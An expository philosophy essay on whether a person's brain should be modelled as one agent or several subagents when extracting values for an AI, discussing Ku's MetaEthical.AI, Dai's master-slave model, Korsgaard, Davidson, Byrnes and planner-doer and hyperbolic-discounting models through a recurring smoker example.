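# One agent or several subagents: how to attribute values to a single brain

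## What does it mean to attribute an agent to a brain, and why does the number matter?

In decision theory and the philosophy of mind, an agent is a system that has beliefs and values and acts on them. A physical description of a brain includes cells, chemicals, voltages and the laws that govern how its state changes, but no beliefs or values. Treating the brain as an agent therefore requires a second description, called a decision algorithm, which specifies what the system believes, what it values and how it uses both to make choices. Attribution means choosing which decision algorithm, or set of them, a given brain counts as implementing. The values in a decision algorithm usually take the form of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the system's choices maximise, or would maximise if it made no mistakes.

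The number matters in practice because some proposals for making an AI act on human values would have it read those values from the decision algorithms in people's brains. This requires determining how many such algorithms each brain contains.

A man who smokes a pack a day wants to quit. He throws his cigarettes away in the morning and buys more by evening. A single decision algorithm might describe him, with a utility function that gives some weight to nicotine and some to his lungs. He might also consist of two subagents, one that craves cigarettes and one that fears for his health, which take turns controlling his actions. A subagent is a part of a mind that has its own aims and usually its own beliefs. Or perhaps only the part that wants to quit holds his real values, and the craving is just an urge, like an itch. All three accounts fit his behavior, but they differ over what someone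 trying to help him should bring about.

| Outcome | Value to the craving part | Value to the health part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pack a day | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One cigarette a day | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| No cigarettes | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A helper who infers one utility function from the man's purchases will put the pack first. A helper who counts only the health part will want him to stop altogether. Adding the two columns favours one cigarette a day, which neither part ranks highest. Addition is one aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several utility functions or rankings into one, and using it means assuming that a point of craving is worth as much as a point of health. The number of agents determines whether there is one ranking to find or several to combine, but not what the final ranking is, since a helper who sees a single agent could still treat the evening purchase as a lapse.

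### June Ku's construction

The philosopher June Ku has tried to turn attribution into a calculation. She released her construction, MetaEthical.AI, as program code in 2019 and explained it in prose later that year in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. It takes mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and produces a utility function for an AI to maximise. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of those brains, as she explains again in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). Nobody could therefore run the construction as written, but it defines what a practical system should try to approximate. When a reader doubted that it was computable even in principle, Ku identified one uncomputable part, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given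 output), and proposed replacing it with a finite approximation.

The starting point is a causal Markov model of the brain. A causal model, in computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, consists of variables and functions that give each variable's value from the values of its causes. It lets us work out what would happen if something outside the system changed one of the variables. In a Markov model, a transition rule takes the brain from its present state to the next without reference to its earlier history.

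Next come a candidate decision algorithm and a function that maps brain states to decision states. A decision state might be that the smoker believes there is a pack in the drawer, wants a cigarette and has yet to choose. The map counts as an implementation only if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route the brain runs forward by its own causal laws, and the map then translates the result. On the other, the map translates the starting state and the decision algorithm computes the decision from there. If *b* is a brain state, *T* the brain's transition rule, *f* the map and *D* the decision algorithm's own rule, the condition is roughly

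*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

for every state *b*. If the man's motor cortex sends his hand to the drawer, then the decision algorithm, fed with the translated beliefs and wants, must also arrive at the drawer.

This kind of match is too easy to achieve. A man who lights a cigarette may value his health and believe that smoking is harmless, or he may know the harm and value the cigarette more, and either account explains his action. Ku addresses this partly by considering how the brain would respond to every possible input, not only the inputs it actually receives. A convincing lecture on lung cancer would change the man's behaviour in the first case but not the second. Many candidates would still match, so she uses four criteria to choose among them.

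One criterion is compression. The decision algorithm and its map should let us write the brain's transition rule in much less space than a list of states would take. For example, "He dislikes withdrawal and expects it about three hours after a cigarette" is short and predicts a lot. A second criterion is coherence, which requires the beliefs to obey the laws of probability and agree with the causal models that the algorithm represents. A third is instrumental rationality, which requires the choices to serve the values. Ku applies it both to values about outcomes and to higher-order values, which concern what to value or how to decide. Coherence and instrumental rationality together express the principle of charity, which is to prefer interpretations that make a system's beliefs and choices coherent and reasonable. The last criterion is ambition, which requires the algorithm to explain as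 much of the brain as possible. Without it, a simple algorithm that explains only the blink reflex might score better than those that explain much more of the brain.

The criteria conflict. An interpreter could make every one of the smoker's purchases perfectly rational by adding enough special clauses, but the description would be very long. A short description will leave what he does on some evenings unexplained or count it as an error.

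After identifying a brain's decision algorithm, Ku defines the brain's rational utility function as the one the algorithm would arrive at, rather than its current one, if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. "Optimal" here means optimal according to the higher-order values. If the smoker wishes that cigarettes meant nothing to him, and his standards for what to value support that wish, then losing the taste for them is an improvement by those standards. A distortion is a change in value with any other cause, such as noise, bias or mere association. Ku first hoped to extract a person's higher-order criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but she came to think the brain was too messy for that. Her final specification simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight the better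 its prescriptions satisfy the person's own higher-order criteria, the more likely it is, and the more it preserves what Ku calls agential identity, meaning the absence of distortion.

A commenter on the 2019 summary doubted that anyone could separate distortions from values, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and removing distortions might also remove much of what makes people individual. Ku replied that she does not measure people against a universal norm. She defines a distortion as a change that the person's own higher-order criteria did not produce, and she treats a criterion outweighed by others as an overruled reason, not a distortion. This answers the worry about uniformity better than the worry about method, because the distinction then depends entirely on the higher-order criteria, which the attribution step must also identify.

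In the last step, Ku combines the utility functions of different people. She first translates each person's rational utility function from their own mental vocabulary into the things in the world it refers to, so that everyone's functions concern the same objects. She then applies a social welfare function, the kind of rule economists devised to combine different people's preferences. She likens the result to a centre of gravity among them. Her first version used only rankings, and a commenter pointed out that a ranking does not determine how to choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes.

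### Where the number enters

This construction fixes the number of agents at one, by assumption, in the attribution step. Ku's summary defines a brain's decision algorithm as *the* one that best satisfies the criteria, and her code accordingly gives each brain exactly one. The search compares single algorithms with each other but never compares the best single algorithm with the best pair, whether by description length or by any other test. A brain that held two subagents would therefore be modelled as one agent with the best-fitting utility function, and the rest of its behaviour would be treated as error.

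Yet Ku's construction already aggregates values within one person. The smoker's possible continuations include one in which he talks to his doctor tomorrow, one in which he loses a friend to emphysema, and one in which he never thinks about smoking again. A social welfare function combines what he would value in all of them. At most one of these futures will happen, and his future selves never compete to control the same action. Subagents do, because they are active in the same brain at the same time. Ku's construction doesn't include subagents, although a social welfare function is the kind of tool needed to combine their values.

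To allow for subagents, the attribution step would return a set of decision algorithms, and a further rule would combine their values into the person's. This small change in form would have larger consequences. If we attribute one algorithm to the smoker, his evening purchase is either a failure of instrumental rationality or evidence that he cares less about his lungs than he claims. If we attribute two, it may be a successful act by the craving part. And if the subagents' utility functions entered directly into the social welfare function across people, the smoker would have two entries and his contented neighbour only one.

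Whether the number of agents is a fact about the brain depends on what attribution is. Ku holds that beliefs and desires are real, and that a physical state is a belief or a desire when it plays the right role. To specify the roles, she combines the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. A commenter on the 2021 talk objected that preferences belong to our model of the human. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict which button a person will press without mentioning wants, so if one attribution is said to explain the brain better, we have to ask for whom. The commenter would have such a being model people by the people's own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. On that view,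 a person's sense of being one agent, or of being divided, would bear directly on the right number, whereas on Ku's view it is one more piece of behaviour to explain.

The same discussion raised a problem about conflict between parts. A thermostat contains a spring that opens or closes a switch, but you can't tell from the spring whether the device heats or cools the room, because that depends on whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner. To find out whether two such thermostats work against each other, you have to trace the wires. If desires are like this, inspecting the brain alone could not show that two of its parts want incompatible things. Ku answers that a brain comes to refer to outside things through the way it reasons about the causes of its sensations, and that this reasoning can be found in the brain. This answer suits a part that does such reasoning, but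 it is less clear how it helps with a part that does none, and a craving may well be such a part.

### Wei Dai's toy agent

Ten years before Ku's code, Wei Dai described a small imaginary agent for testing any proposal to extract a person's preferences. Dai presented it in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), which he based largely on the writings of the economist Robin Hanson. The agent has two subagents, which Dai calls the master and the slave. The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind and the slave for the conscious parts.

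The unconscious part has a fairly simple utility function and values health, sex, status and power for their own sake. It cannot move the body, but it controls the conscious part by delivering pleasure and pain and by directly changing what the conscious part values. It may reward the conscious part for finding something tasty, or give it an obsession with number theory because a mathematician's reputation brings status. The conscious part makes all the decisions about action. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues any other aims the unconscious part has given it, but it normally doesn't know about this arrangement. From its point of view, certain events bring pleasure or pain, and its interests sometimes change for no apparent reason. If the unconscious part finds a better way to gain status, the number theorist may wake up convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that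 politics and philanthropy are what matter.

Dai points to several human traits that the toy model reproduces. The agent likes pleasure but refuses to have its pleasure centres stimulated for life, because that would bring it little status or power and its unconscious part has installed an aversion to it. It honestly says that it loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part that speaks does not know about the pursuit of status. It wants power for altruistic reasons but often drops the altruism once its power is secure. Its interests can be as odd and varied as model trains and abstract art. Dai says the model leaves out akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, so it does not cover the smoker's trouble. Unlike the smoker, who feels his conflict every evening, Dai's agent cannot feel its conflict, so a method that relied on asking the agent what it wants would miss half of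 it.

Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences a method should extract. The first treats the conscious and unconscious parts as one individual. The unconscious part's values then look like the agent's real ends, and number theory and philanthropy look like means. Dai observes that every mind contains subroutines with assigned subgoals, and that nobody counts those subgoals among the mind's true preferences. This answer is an instance of the unified model, the view that one decision algorithm describes a person best. Dai raises two considerations against it. First, perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and only the conscious part is supposed to be conscious. Second, the conscious part runs things from day to day and could revolt. In an altruistic phase, it might program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part had time to delete the altruism.

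Those considerations favour extracting only the conscious part's preferences. This is a form of the one-part view, on which several systems produce a person's choices but only one holds the person's real values. Dai uses consciousness to pick out that part, though higher-order values could be used instead. He objects that the conscious part's values are neither stable nor consistent. A scan might find a mathematician on Monday and a philanthropist on Friday, and he thinks it wrong for the outcome to depend on such an accident. A commenter disagreed, because people still want what they want after learning that chance played a part in it, as people in love do. This reply has some force for values that persist, but less for values that are about to change again.

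The remaining answer treats the two parts as separate individuals and looks for a compromise between their preferences. This is the coalition model, in which a person is best described as several subagents and a rule for how they interact. Dai thought it closest to Hanson's position but admitted that he did not understand the rationale. A commenter suggested that the unconscious part notices changes late and adjusts values imprecisely, and that the conscious part suffers because it cannot foresee the adjustments. Both would gain if the conscious part's values were closer to the unconscious part's, because they would then need correcting less often. The drawback is that a person who sincerely denies seeking status wins allies more easily than one who admits to it. Dai accepted this for everyday dealings but returned to the revolt, asking whether the conscious part would have any duty to respect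 the other part's preferences if it could use a powerful AI to take over for good. The commenter thought so complete a redesign of the mind was too remote for a reliable opinion. The case for compromise therefore depends on mutual convenience, which gives two parts that are stuck with each other a reason to settle, but no reason to count the weaker one's values once the other can do without it.

In this toy example, the unified model and a one-part view that favoured the unconscious part would both give health, sex, status and power as the brain's values. But the one-part view would exclude the conscious part's own ends, whereas on the unified model the conscious part has none.

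Ku's construction, applied by hand to Dai's agent, gives different results depending on which decision algorithm the four criteria select. If they select an algorithm for the whole agent, the turn from number theory to philanthropy is only a change of means, and the rational utility function ranks outcomes by health, sex, status and power. If they select the conscious part's algorithm, the same turn is a change of value that none of that part's own criteria called for. Ku's definition counts this as a distortion, so the continuations in which it happens lose weight. That would weaken Dai's complaint about instability, because later rewrites would count for less, but the values in place on the day of the scan would still be an accident of timing.

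Several commenters on Dai's post denied that his two parts resemble anything in a human mind. One argued that neither part of a real mind is itself an agent, and that the model explains a person by putting two smaller people inside. They compared the conscious part to a graphics chip, an add-on that draws pictures for others and takes credit for work done elsewhere. Another saw no coherent master, only leftovers of natural selection that push people around without a plan. Dai answered that he had stipulated stable and consistent values for the unconscious part, and that real humans are much more complicated. The stipulation is legitimate in a test case, because a method that cannot identify whose preferences to extract from two clearly defined subagents will do no better with less clearly defined ones. But the model is not evidence that a brain contains two agents, and Dai's question about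 whose preferences to extract applies to a person only to the extent that some parts of the brain have aims as definite as the ones he stipulated.

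## What is the case for treating a person as one agent?

If no part of a human brain has aims as definite as those Dai stipulated, the natural fallback is the unified model. One argument for it starts from the fact that a person has only one body.

### One body, one decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person is just a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no deeper self behind them. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) granted for the sake of argument that there is no such self, but argued that we still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one agent.

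Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the two halves of a brain disagree about what to do and each send their own orders to the limbs. The body pulls in two directions, and neither half achieves anything. The halves have to reach a single decision somehow, because they share one body. In the same way, the smoker can't both walk to the shop and stay at home.

Her other premise is that a person deliberates as if he stood above his competing desires. When the smoker asks himself whether to go out, he looks for a reason to act on the craving or the fear, rather than waiting to see which turns out stronger. He may count the strength of the craving as a reason, but that is different from the craving simply winning. By choosing this way he treats some principle of choice as his own, and for Korsgaard this identification unifies him as an agent. She extends the argument over time, since most of what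 people care about takes a while. Even if a series of different agents occupied one body, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. Someone who decides to quit smoking has to think of himself as the person who will still be abstaining next month.

These arguments may show only that a person must act as one agent, not that a person is one. Jonny Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, raises this objection against arguments for unity over time, but it applies equally to unity at a moment. Korsgaard compares unity to free will, because people who deliberate must think of themselves as free. Anomaly replies that if our choices are fully determined, feeling free is irrelevant. He adds that practical reasoning depends on facts it did not produce, as when someone deciding between two trains to Brooklyn relies on beliefs about where the trains go. Korsgaard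 had already answered a similar objection by saying that it assumes the scientific view of ourselves takes priority over the practical one, which is the point in dispute. Her answer may justify the smoker in thinking of himself as one agent when he decides what to do. It helps less if an outsider wants to know what the smoker's brain implements, because the outsider is trying to describe him.

Korsgaard's own comparison is also compatible with the coalition model. Parfit compared a person to a nation, a group of people with a shared territory and history. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which has a constitution for settling conflicts and gives certain decisions authority over the whole. A state can act as one agent, but its citizens still have interests of their own. Her argument therefore supports the need for some rule that turns conflicting motives into one decision,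 but it doesn't show that the motives belong to a single holder of values.

Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) makes unity part of what it is to be an agent. Michael Garnett, in the review *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), finds two kinds of unity in the book. A person has the minimal kind if any principle determines what they do. The more demanding kind comes in degrees and requires that the principle unify the person well. Garnett accepts that the demanding kind may be a good thing but sees no proof that agency requires it. There may be unified and disunified agents, just as there are clever and stupid ones. If he is right, the smoker could be a single, poorly unified agent.

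### What interpretation requires

Another argument for treating a person as one agent starts from how an interpreter works out anyone's beliefs and values. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Donald Davidson holds that nobody can attribute a belief or desire in isolation, a position known as holism. For example, to think that a piece of ice is melting, a person must have many true beliefs about ice, water, cold and solidity. The interpreter therefore has to work out a whole system of attitudes at once. This involves too many unknowns to do without the principle of charity, which for Davidson includes assuming that most of the other person's beliefs are true.

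A smoker's craving and his fear for his lungs both depend on what he believes about cigarettes, shops and money. An interpreter who split him into two complete agents would have to attribute most of those beliefs twice, which favours treating him as a single agent.

Yet Davidson himself divides the mind in his essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982). He takes an example from Freud, in which a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, the man realises that the branch may stick out of the hedge and hurt someone, so he gets off and goes back to return it to the path. So far his reasons explain everything he does. Davidson then supposes that the man goes back even though he judged the trip not worth his time, all things considered, and believed that people should act on their best judgement.

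In Davidson's analysis, the man's wish to move the branch gives him a reason to return, though one that he thinks is outweighed. The wish also causes him to ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement, without being a reason against that principle. Between two people, it is ordinary for a mental state to cause something without being a reason for it. If a gardener grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour in, the gardener's wish causes the neighbour's craving to see the flower, but it isn't the neighbour's reason for anything. Davidson concludes that one mind can contain partly independent structures that affect each other in this way, each more consistent than the mind as a whole.

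Davidson divides the mind as little as he can. Conflicting desires don't require a division, because a man who judges that his time matters more than going back to move a branch must already have weighed the two together. Davidson draws a boundary only where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. He makes no claim about how many parts there are or how long they last. The parts can overlap, so one belief can belong to several, and none of them has to be an agent itself. A mind divided in this sense could still be a single agent.

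Davidson admits that charity conflicts with even this much division, and says the conflict is a matter of degree. Masako Ota, in the Japanese article *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* (2005), finds the division inconsistent with Davidson's holism and thinks that motives can explain irrational beliefs more simply. The philosopher John Heil thought the divided mind implausible once the metaphor is spelled out, and thought other models could explain irrationality without it. Miguel Amen reports both objections and tries to answer them in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. If these critics are right, the unified model needs no exception for the man in the park.

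A different challenge threatens the whole appeal to charity. Joel Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a mind could contain modules, or specialised psychological mechanisms, so irrational that they defy charitable interpretation. If so, the interpreter's need for coherence would not guarantee that the person is a coherent agent.

Davidson's boundaries are a poor guide to how many agents a brain contains. He notes that humming a tune may bring back a name, although the tune is no reason for the memory. He also notes that people sometimes set out to change their own desires. If the smoker trains himself to find cigarettes disgusting, his concern for his health causes the change, but the craving itself gives him no reason for it. Davidson considers this kind of self-reform admirable. If every such boundary separated two agents, remembering a name and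 improving one's character would each require an extra agent.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Ku draws on, gives the interpreter a more practical test. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett counts any system as a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour from what it ought to believe and want in its situation. The smoker's employer, landlord and doctor can predict most of what he does by treating him as one believer. But the stance also works on chess programs and companies, and it might work on a craving, so its success with the whole person doesn't rule out success with the parts. On Dennett's test, we have to compare how much of the man's behaviour each description predicts for the effort it takes.

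### Can one agent explain the conflict?

One agent with several desires can look divided. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* describes a student called Jeremy who sits down to study but goes for a walk to clear his head. He enters a bookshop to look at a book, meets his friend Neil before he finds it, and joins him at a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without having read or drunk anything. Korsgaard presents him as disunified. Garnett replies in a review by changing only the background. In this version, the book is a rare edition that Jeremy's father would love, and Neil is someone whose affection Jeremy hopes to win. Jeremy does the same things that evening, but he is now a person with three steady projects who has bad luck.

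The smoker's case is harder, because he undoes in the evening what he did in the morning, but a single agent with limited time for thought can behave this way. Suppose an evening's smoking always does 6 points of harm to his health. The relief is worth 10 points on a hard evening and 4 on an easy one, and a trip to the shop subtracts 1 point. If there is a pack in the drawer, he smokes from habit, without weighing the options. If the drawer is empty, he has to decide whether to go out, and he weighs the options correctly.

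| Morning choice | Hard evening | Easy evening |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pack | Smokes: 10 − 6 = 4 | Smokes: 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Throw it away | Buys more: 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | Stays at home: 0 |

Let *p* be the chance of a hard evening. Keeping the pack is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, on average. Throwing it away is worth 3*p*, which is more whenever *p* is below two-thirds. If half his evenings are hard, he should throw the pack away, which averages 1.5 points instead of 1, and he will buy another on the hard evenings. One utility function therefore explains both why he throws the pack away in the morning and why he sometimes buys another in the evening.

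The habit in this example is where limited computation comes in. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described a general method for such cases, resource-rational analysis, in an article of that name in 2020. They look for the mental procedure that gives the best balance between good decisions and the cost of making them. Roughly, the best procedure *h* maximises

expected utility of acting on *h* − cost of running *h*.

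A habit saves the smoker from deliberating over every cigarette, but it leads to some mistakes on easy evenings. Emptying the drawer reduces those mistakes with little effort.

The same man can also be modeled as two subagents. The craving part controls the evenings and weighs only the relief against the trip to the shop. The health part controls the mornings and counts only the harm. The craving part goes to the shop on easy evenings too, because even 4 points of relief outweigh the 1 point lost to the trip. The health part throws the pack away every morning because this at least secures a smoke-free afternoon.

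The two models predict different behaviour. The single agent stays at home on easy evenings, but the pair never does. The single agent would also refuse a free lock that kept him from cigarettes all evening, because the lock would give him 0 points and an empty drawer gives him 3*p*. The health part would pay for the lock. People do pay for such things, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie bases a theory of competing interests partly on that fact.

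The man in the original example buys cigarettes every evening. To describe him as a single agent with the utilities in the table, we would have to add that he expects an easy evening far too often and never learns from experience. That mistake is believable for a week, but after a year the one-agent description has lost much of its advantage in simplicity. The coalition model also adds complexity, because it needs a second utility function and a rule for which subagent is in control.

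The smoker's uncertainty about how much he values his health might also explain some of the conflict. He may treat a morning cough or a miserable evening as evidence, and his estimate would then rise and fall with no change in who is in control. But someone who obeys the laws of probability can't expect his estimate to be lower by evening, because if he did, he would already have lowered it. Uncertainty therefore explains irregular wavering better than a reversal that comes at the same time every day.

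The weakness of these explanations is that an analyst who can choose the desires, doubts and effort of thinking after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour, even that of two agents, look like the work of one. Independent measurements would make the explanations more convincing. For example, an analyst could estimate the effort of thinking from how long people take to decide, or check the single utility function against neural evidence for a common value scale.

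### Agents inside agents

A subagent might have conflicts of its own. If the craving part is clever enough to make plans and outwit the health part, it might also be torn between smoking the last cigarette now and saving it for bedtime. If explaining that conflict requires two more subagents, the same question arises about each of them, and so on without end. If it doesn't, because a single agent can have conflicting desires, then the smoker's original conflict didn't require subagents either. Davidson describes a related complaint against Freud, that each part of the divided mind becomes a little woman, man or child. Some of Dai's commenters made much the same complaint about his master and slave.

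The usual reply is that the parts can be simpler than the whole. Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that little people in the head spoil an explanation only if they have all the abilities it was meant to explain. A team of narrower, more ignorant ones is progress, and a theorist can keep dividing their work until a simple machine could do each job. The craving part might only make cigarettes more appealing as blood nicotine falls. It would have no plans or conflicts of its own, so the regress would stop there.

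This reply is sound, but it limits which parts the coalition model can use. The simpler a part is, the less reason we have to say that it values anything. If a mechanism only makes cigarettes more appealing, we have no more reason to give it a say in the smoker's life than to give his thirst one. We have more reason to give a say to a part that plans and bargains, but such a part needs explaining almost as much as the person does. The coalition model therefore needs parts that are complex enough to have values but still much simpler than a person, and the regress objection doesn't show that no such parts exist.

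### One learner and its rewards

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, has proposed an account of motivation with very simple parts. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he treats the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner, a system that builds a model of the world from experience, learns from past rewards how good or bad things tend to be, and chooses the plans that its model predicts will turn out best.

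Byrnes explains this by imagining an agent that makes plans and a "demon" that edits the agent's desires. The agent starts out wanting nothing. Whenever its reward differs from what its desires predicted, the demon adjusts them. If the agent gave an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon makes that outcome less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world or the desires it edits, so it relies on crude rules, such as changing the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

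Byrnes thinks that in the human brain, the neocortex learns most of the world model, while evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem help calculate how desirable each plan is and correct the learned desires. Other areas predict a plan's effects on the body, such as whether it calls for salivating or tensing up. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions and can change their weights from moment to moment. A plan that involves eating scores higher when a person is hungry and lower when they are full. If nicotine works similarly, the smoker could find a pack of cigarettes nearly worthless at breakfast and very attractive by evening, while remaining the same agent.

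The account also suggests why a person can seem to have inner parts, although Byrnes doesn't discuss subagents by name. He points out that the same plan may seem desirable or undesirable depending on how we think about it. The smoker may want to go to the shop when he thinks of the relief, but not when he thinks of his lungs. What feels like an argument between two parts could be one planner thinking about the same trip in two ways.

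This arrangement resembles Dai's toy agent, since one part of the brain changes what another part wants. But Dai's master has a plan for gaining status, while Byrnes's demon only corrects prediction errors. The planner can still conflict with the demon. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brainstem and hypothalamus changed his favourite ice cream, but he would mind very much if they made him stop loving his children. On this account, the conflict is between an agent and a mechanism that can rewrite it, so it doesn't require a second agent with views about his children.

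Byrnes offers this as a simplified theory of the brain. His claim that the brain always chooses the more desirable of two available plans can't count as evidence for a single agent, because he means it to be almost true by definition. If someone exercises without wanting to, Byrnes would say they must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable overall. We could say the same of the smoker, whatever he does in the evening.

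Even if Byrnes is right, a single agent need not have a single utility function. The demon edits desires piece by piece, and nothing ensures that the results are consistent. Byrnes expects some conflicts to fade, for instance when a person finds a plan that serves both desires, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed. Someone trying to read the smoker's values from his brain might find only one agent, but one that prefers a pack of cigarettes to none under one description of the choice and reverses that preference under another.

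## What is the case for treating a person as several agents?

People sometimes pay to have fewer options, and much of the coalition model's appeal comes from explaining why. One example is the smoker who would buy a lock to keep himself from cigarettes all evening. Another is Christmas clubs, savings accounts that held customers' money until December. For many years they paid no interest, so an ordinary savings account looked better in every way. Standard consumer theory implies that nobody can gain by restricting their own choices. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) argued that people joined the clubs because the clubs kept them from spending the money, and that explaining this requires a controller and something to control.

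### A planner and a series of doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981) model a person as one planner and a separate doer for each period of life. The doer in period *t* chooses that period's consumption, *c*ₜ, and gets a satisfaction *Z*ₜ(*c*ₜ) that rises with consumption. It cares only about its own satisfaction, not about the other doers. The planner consumes nothing, and its utility function *V*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, ..., *Z*ₜ, ...) depends on the satisfaction of all the doers. The doers share a single lifetime budget, so whatever today's doer spends is unavailable to later doers.

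A planner with complete control would choose the spending plan that maximises *V*. Without complete control, the planner is like an employer whose staff put their own interests first, and it can limit the doers' options or change their incentives. The planner resembles model-based control, which chooses by looking ahead, and the doers resemble model-free control, which chooses by stored values learned from past reward. But Shefrin and Thaler distinguish the planner from the doers by how far ahead they care, not by how they calculate.

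In their model, Shefrin and Thaler assume that people behave as though they had two sets of preferences, but they don't claim to have found a planner in the brain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining its award of the economics prize to Thaler, presented the model as an account of why people can work out their best plans and still fail to carry them out.

Shefrin and Thaler also saw that a predictable change of preference doesn't by itself justify a lock. They describe a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three in the afternoon, but prefers meat at dinner time. If he knows this, he has no clear reason to buy fish. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. Phoning in his order at three makes sense because he regards his evening preference as a mistake. The smoker's lock therefore shows that he has conflicting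 rankings and which one he sides with when he buys it, but not whether the planner's ranking deserves that support.

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) develops the idea with a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both get the same utility from what happens in a given period, but a short-run self cares only about its own period. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so lowers their utility in that period. If we assume that this loss is larger when people are making other mental effort, the model explains why they find temptation harder to resist when they have something else on their minds. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, for example, people chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often when they were memorising seven digits than two.

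In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) showed that the original model's predictions depended too heavily on the timing of decisions, and changed if the theorist added periods in which the person could do nothing. They fixed this by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future. The number of agents also depends on how the theorist divides time. A smoker has 365 doers if a year is divided into days and 8,760 if it is divided into hours, and neither is a plausible count of agents in his brain.

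### Bargaining between interests

George Ainslie objects that nothing in such models stops the doer from seizing control of its own utility function. He also thinks that planner and doer are roles which the same process can play in turn. Someone who wants good relationships may have to restrain a wish for revenge, but the wish for revenge needs patience too, and may have to restrain an urge to strike too early. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), Ainslie derives the conflict from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. The present value of a reward is

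*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *A* is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* is the person's impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting. Standard economic theory uses exponential discounting instead, in which each extra year of delay removes the same proportion of the value that is left.

Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often preferred $100 in six years to $50 in four. The smaller sum comes two years earlier in both choices. If *k* is 2 a year, the formula gives:

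| Choice | Value of $50 | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 in 1 year or $100 in 3 years | 50 / (1 + 2) = 16.7 | 100 / (1 + 6) = 14.3 |
| $50 in 4 years or $100 in 6 years | 50 / (1 + 8) = 5.6 | 100 / (1 + 12) = 7.7 |

Someone who faced the second choice and could change their mind later would favour the $100 until the $50 was a year and a half away, and would then switch. An exponential discounter would never switch, because waiting multiplies both values by the same factor. The reversal requires no new information or arousal, since even the nearer $50 is a year away. Researchers have found such reversals in people, over periods from days to decades, and in pigeons. Pigeons will even peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a small amount of food immediately and more food after a wait.

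The same formula fits the smoker's timetable. Suppose an evening's smoking gives him 6 points at once, an evening without it gives him 10 points a day later, and *k* is 1 a day. At nine in the evening, smoking is worth 6 points and abstaining only 10 / (1 + 1) = 5, so he smokes. More than twelve hours earlier, abstaining is worth more, so he throws his cigarettes away at seven in the morning.

Ainslie describes the conflict as one between interests, which are processes that seek reward. At any moment, nearer rewards strengthen some interests and more distant rewards strengthen others. The smoker's interests all have access to everything he knows. They also share some aims, since the interest in smoking tonight also favors his having healthy lungs next year. Ainslie calls this conflict limited warfare and thinks the interests settle it by bargaining over time.

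The bargain works because hyperbolic values fall slowly at long delays, which makes a series of later rewards worth a lot in total. Ainslie gives the example of four rewards of 10 points, 10 time units apart, with *k* at 0.9 per unit. Ten units before the first reward, they are worth 1.0 + 0.526 + 0.357 + 0.270, or about 2.15 points. An exponential discounter who also valued the first reward at 1.0 would value all four at only 1.11. If the smoker had to decide about several evenings at once, his totals at nine o'clock would be:

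| Evenings decided together | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 15.6 |

If he chooses for four or more evenings at once, he would rather abstain, even with the first cigarette within reach. But he doesn't have to decide about a whole week at once. He could smoke tonight and leave the abstaining to his later selves, which would be worth 18.2 points, more than anything in the table. If every later self reasoned the same way, he would smoke all week. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate.

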